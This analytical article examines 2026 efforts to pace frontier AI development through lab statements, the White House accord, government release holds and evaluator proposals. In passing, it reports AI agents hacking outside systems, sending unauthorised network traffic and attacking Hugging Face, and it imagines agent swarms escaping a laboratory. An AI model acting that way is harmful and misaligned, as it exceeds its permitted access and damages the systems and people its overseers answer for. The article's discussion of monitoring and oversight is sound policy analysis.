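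On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

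The employees asked for the means to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That could matter where developers would rather slow down together but race because they expect their rivals to race. But a company gives up almost nothing by signing, so its rivals learn little from the signature about what it will do.

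In September, company leaders went further and said that development should slow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives".

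Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September, a date that comes from Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to every leading developer
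- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which companies in democratic countries would agree on with government support
- an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, embedded evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with the general approach, though he thought the specifics needed more work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) records both replies but mentions no commitment from either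 man's company.

After one company promised to host evaluators, a rival made the same promise within days, which supports Amodei's claim that companies copy good practices. But a company can host evaluators and still develop AI at full speed. If someone set a limit on that speed, evaluators would make it easier to check whether companies were complying.

On 30 November, Amodei published his principles for legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later that day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

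A limit on how intelligent AI may become would affect developers differently from a limit on how fast it improves. Suppose the best model scores 100 on some scale and improves by 10 points a month. A ceiling of 150 would let developers race for five months and then stop them until somebody raised it, whereas a speed limit of 5 points a month would slow them immediately but never stop them. Slower companies could catch up while the leader waited at the ceiling, so it would gain less from getting there first. A ceiling would also require everyone to agree on how to measure intelligence beyond the human level, which is harder than comparing a new model with the last one.

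### What the White House accord requires

Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which also trains its own models, did not sign.

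The text sets out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
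- an internal team that checks whether the controls are working and has problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed

None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. A signatory could double its development pace and still comply, as long as it kept its controls working.

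The audits also assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If its policy is to review 1% of its agents' sessions, it could pass by reviewing 1%, even if the dangerous behaviour is in the other 99%. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually fix this by setting minimum requirements for everyone.

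The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them without waiting for that.

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of these practices were already in place and had not always worked. The weak point may be that people don't always act on what the controls find. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking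 outside systems. The accord's most useful idea is probably to have such warnings go directly to a board committee, which might have acted on them.

The signatories and their hosts disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord's wording is weaker, because a company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor for periodic assessments, without giving anyone the access an employee has.

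### What the government held back

The US government delayed some releases in 2026, but not through the accord. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before public release. Participation was voluntary, Newsday reported. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump put off signing that version after the industry and Sacks objected, according to a consultant's account in PPC Land.

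Later in June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company did so to comply with export controls. Nolan says the suspension lasted several weeks, but Fable 5 was available again after about two, on 1 July.

OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Officials had concluded that the model's capabilities were similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic.

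This was the closest thing to a common rule in 2026, since the government held back two rivals for similar reasons within a few weeks. But a common rule helps most when everyone knows what it is, and this one was largely secret. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind the June order (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the published framework, developers can't plan around the threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally to every company.

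The holds also limited deployment, not development. Suppose a company releases a model every 60 days and each one spends 30 days in review. Customers get every model a month late, but they still get six a year. If the company's researchers can use each model during its review, their work may not slow down at all. The extra month does give officials time to find dangerous capabilities.

Trump has shown little interest in limiting development itself. On the day of the accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He also said he was considering a 10-person AI safety committee and would soon appoint an "AI czar". The committee, the czar or Congress could change the policy later, and calls in Congress for new restrictions were growing by the end of November.

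His administration has been more willing to share information about dangers, even with China. During a state visit in September, it took steps towards a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. If a swarm of agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick warning could help the second country detect the attack much sooner. But a hotline doesn't require either country to train or release AI more slowly.

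It is also less than any of the agreements Amodei had proposed. He thought the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Some campaigners want to go straight to an agreement on speed. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international deal to slow AI down.

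### Releases and progress since September

If the leading companies had slowed their releases after September, the time between new models should have increased. The table shows the most capable models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from April 2026, leaving out smaller and cheaper ones.

| Developer | April to June | July to September | October to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview (restricted, April); Fable 5 (9 June) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
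| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 (9 July); GPT-6 Astra (from 3 September) | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled (October); GPT-6.2 Astra (by mid-November) |

Google also kept going, and in October it published an account of how it had developed and tested a new model, Gemini 4 Argon.

Anthropic's releases show no clear change in pace. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out over 153 days, an average of about 11 weeks apart, compared with nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. OpenAI's releases may have slowed a little. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed up to 11 weeks later. OpenAI, acting alone, gave up speed for safety by cancelling the model in between.

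Measurements of capability do not show a slowdown either. On 5 November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 20 November, it reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them about tenfold in a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly about software.

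The releases and measurements are poor tests of the September statements, because developers had probably done much of the work on these models before the statements were made. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until at least January will affect models that come out in 2027. If pacing works, it should be visible in development long before it is visible in products. OpenAI's customers, for example, hardly noticed its pause in August.

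Twelve weeks is also too short to detect even a large change in the trend. Suppose the best model in mid-September had a time horizon of 20 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in early December would have a horizon of about 34 hours. If progress had slowed to half that rate, it would be about 26 hours. One unusually good or bad release could account for the difference, and METR warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

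Rapid progress doesn't prove that the statements, the accord and the government's holds had no effect, because progress might have been faster without them. If progress slows in 2027, the cause might be a shortage of chips or a failed training run. The companies' own decisions are better evidence than the pace of progress. OpenAI stopped training twice and Anthropic delayed a run, but each company decided this on its own, and no public agreement obliges either to keep to a slower pace if the other speeds up.

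### Who should set the pace?

Sacks and other critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies proposing it. In an October 2025 post on X, he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to write rules that hurt its competitors.

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. His proposals would constrain the leader more than most start-ups, which answers part of the charge. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the July statement, though companies that are behind have their own reasons for wanting the leader to slow down. The suspicion is a good reason to examine who gains from each rule, but it doesn't settle whether slowing down would make AI safer, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

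Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, attacks the same proposals because he wants stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first. He noted in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. OpenAI postponed its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

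Karpf's best argument is that evaluators whom a company invites in would lack the influence of bank supervisors, who are backed by a government that puts them inside banks and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning $80,000 would have a strong reason to please the company in the hope of getting a job there later. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators as much as its own staff, the evaluators would depend on the company's money. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

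METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 gives some support to both sides. The published assessment of Anthropic's progress omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it left readers unable to check that evidence. However, METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much progress was accelerating, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would hardly have done.

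Supporters of pacing can also reply that Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would give the evaluators some of the authority that Karpf says they lack. The evaluators' pay would still be a problem unless it came from a public budget or an industry-wide levy. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. These approaches are compatible, and Amodei has said that complying with new rules should not protect a company from liability.

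Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that anyone is well placed to stop. A company can slow itself but not its rivals, so it may lose its position without making the world safer. Investors have staked money on fast development. By one estimate, Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Governments can regulate only within their own borders, and they depend on the companies for services, investment and taxes.

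The argument explains why restraint is rare better than it proves that restraint is impossible. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses "could lose years of work", but the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months and set companies back far less. The US government took a leading model off the market for two weeks. Amodei responds to the fear of losing to China by arguing that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He may be right about a short delay, but the American lead is too small for this to be true of a delay of several years.

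Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publicly name a person who can stop a model and whoever answers for releasing it, but they do not ask anyone to slow down. Each company would also publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. If a company builds a new model in eight weeks and needs twelve to check one, it falls four weeks further behind with every model unless it checks several at once. Publishing these figures would show whether safety work is keeping up, which is what pacing is meant to ensure. A company would also have to report whether anyone had ever used or tested the power to stop a model, and OpenAI could cite GPT-6.1 Astra as an example.

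They argue that one company can start without waiting for the others. They examined 50 older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But people mostly remember the safeguards that lasted, so a fair test would also count rules that one party adopted alone and later gave up, such as Anthropic's original promise to pause.
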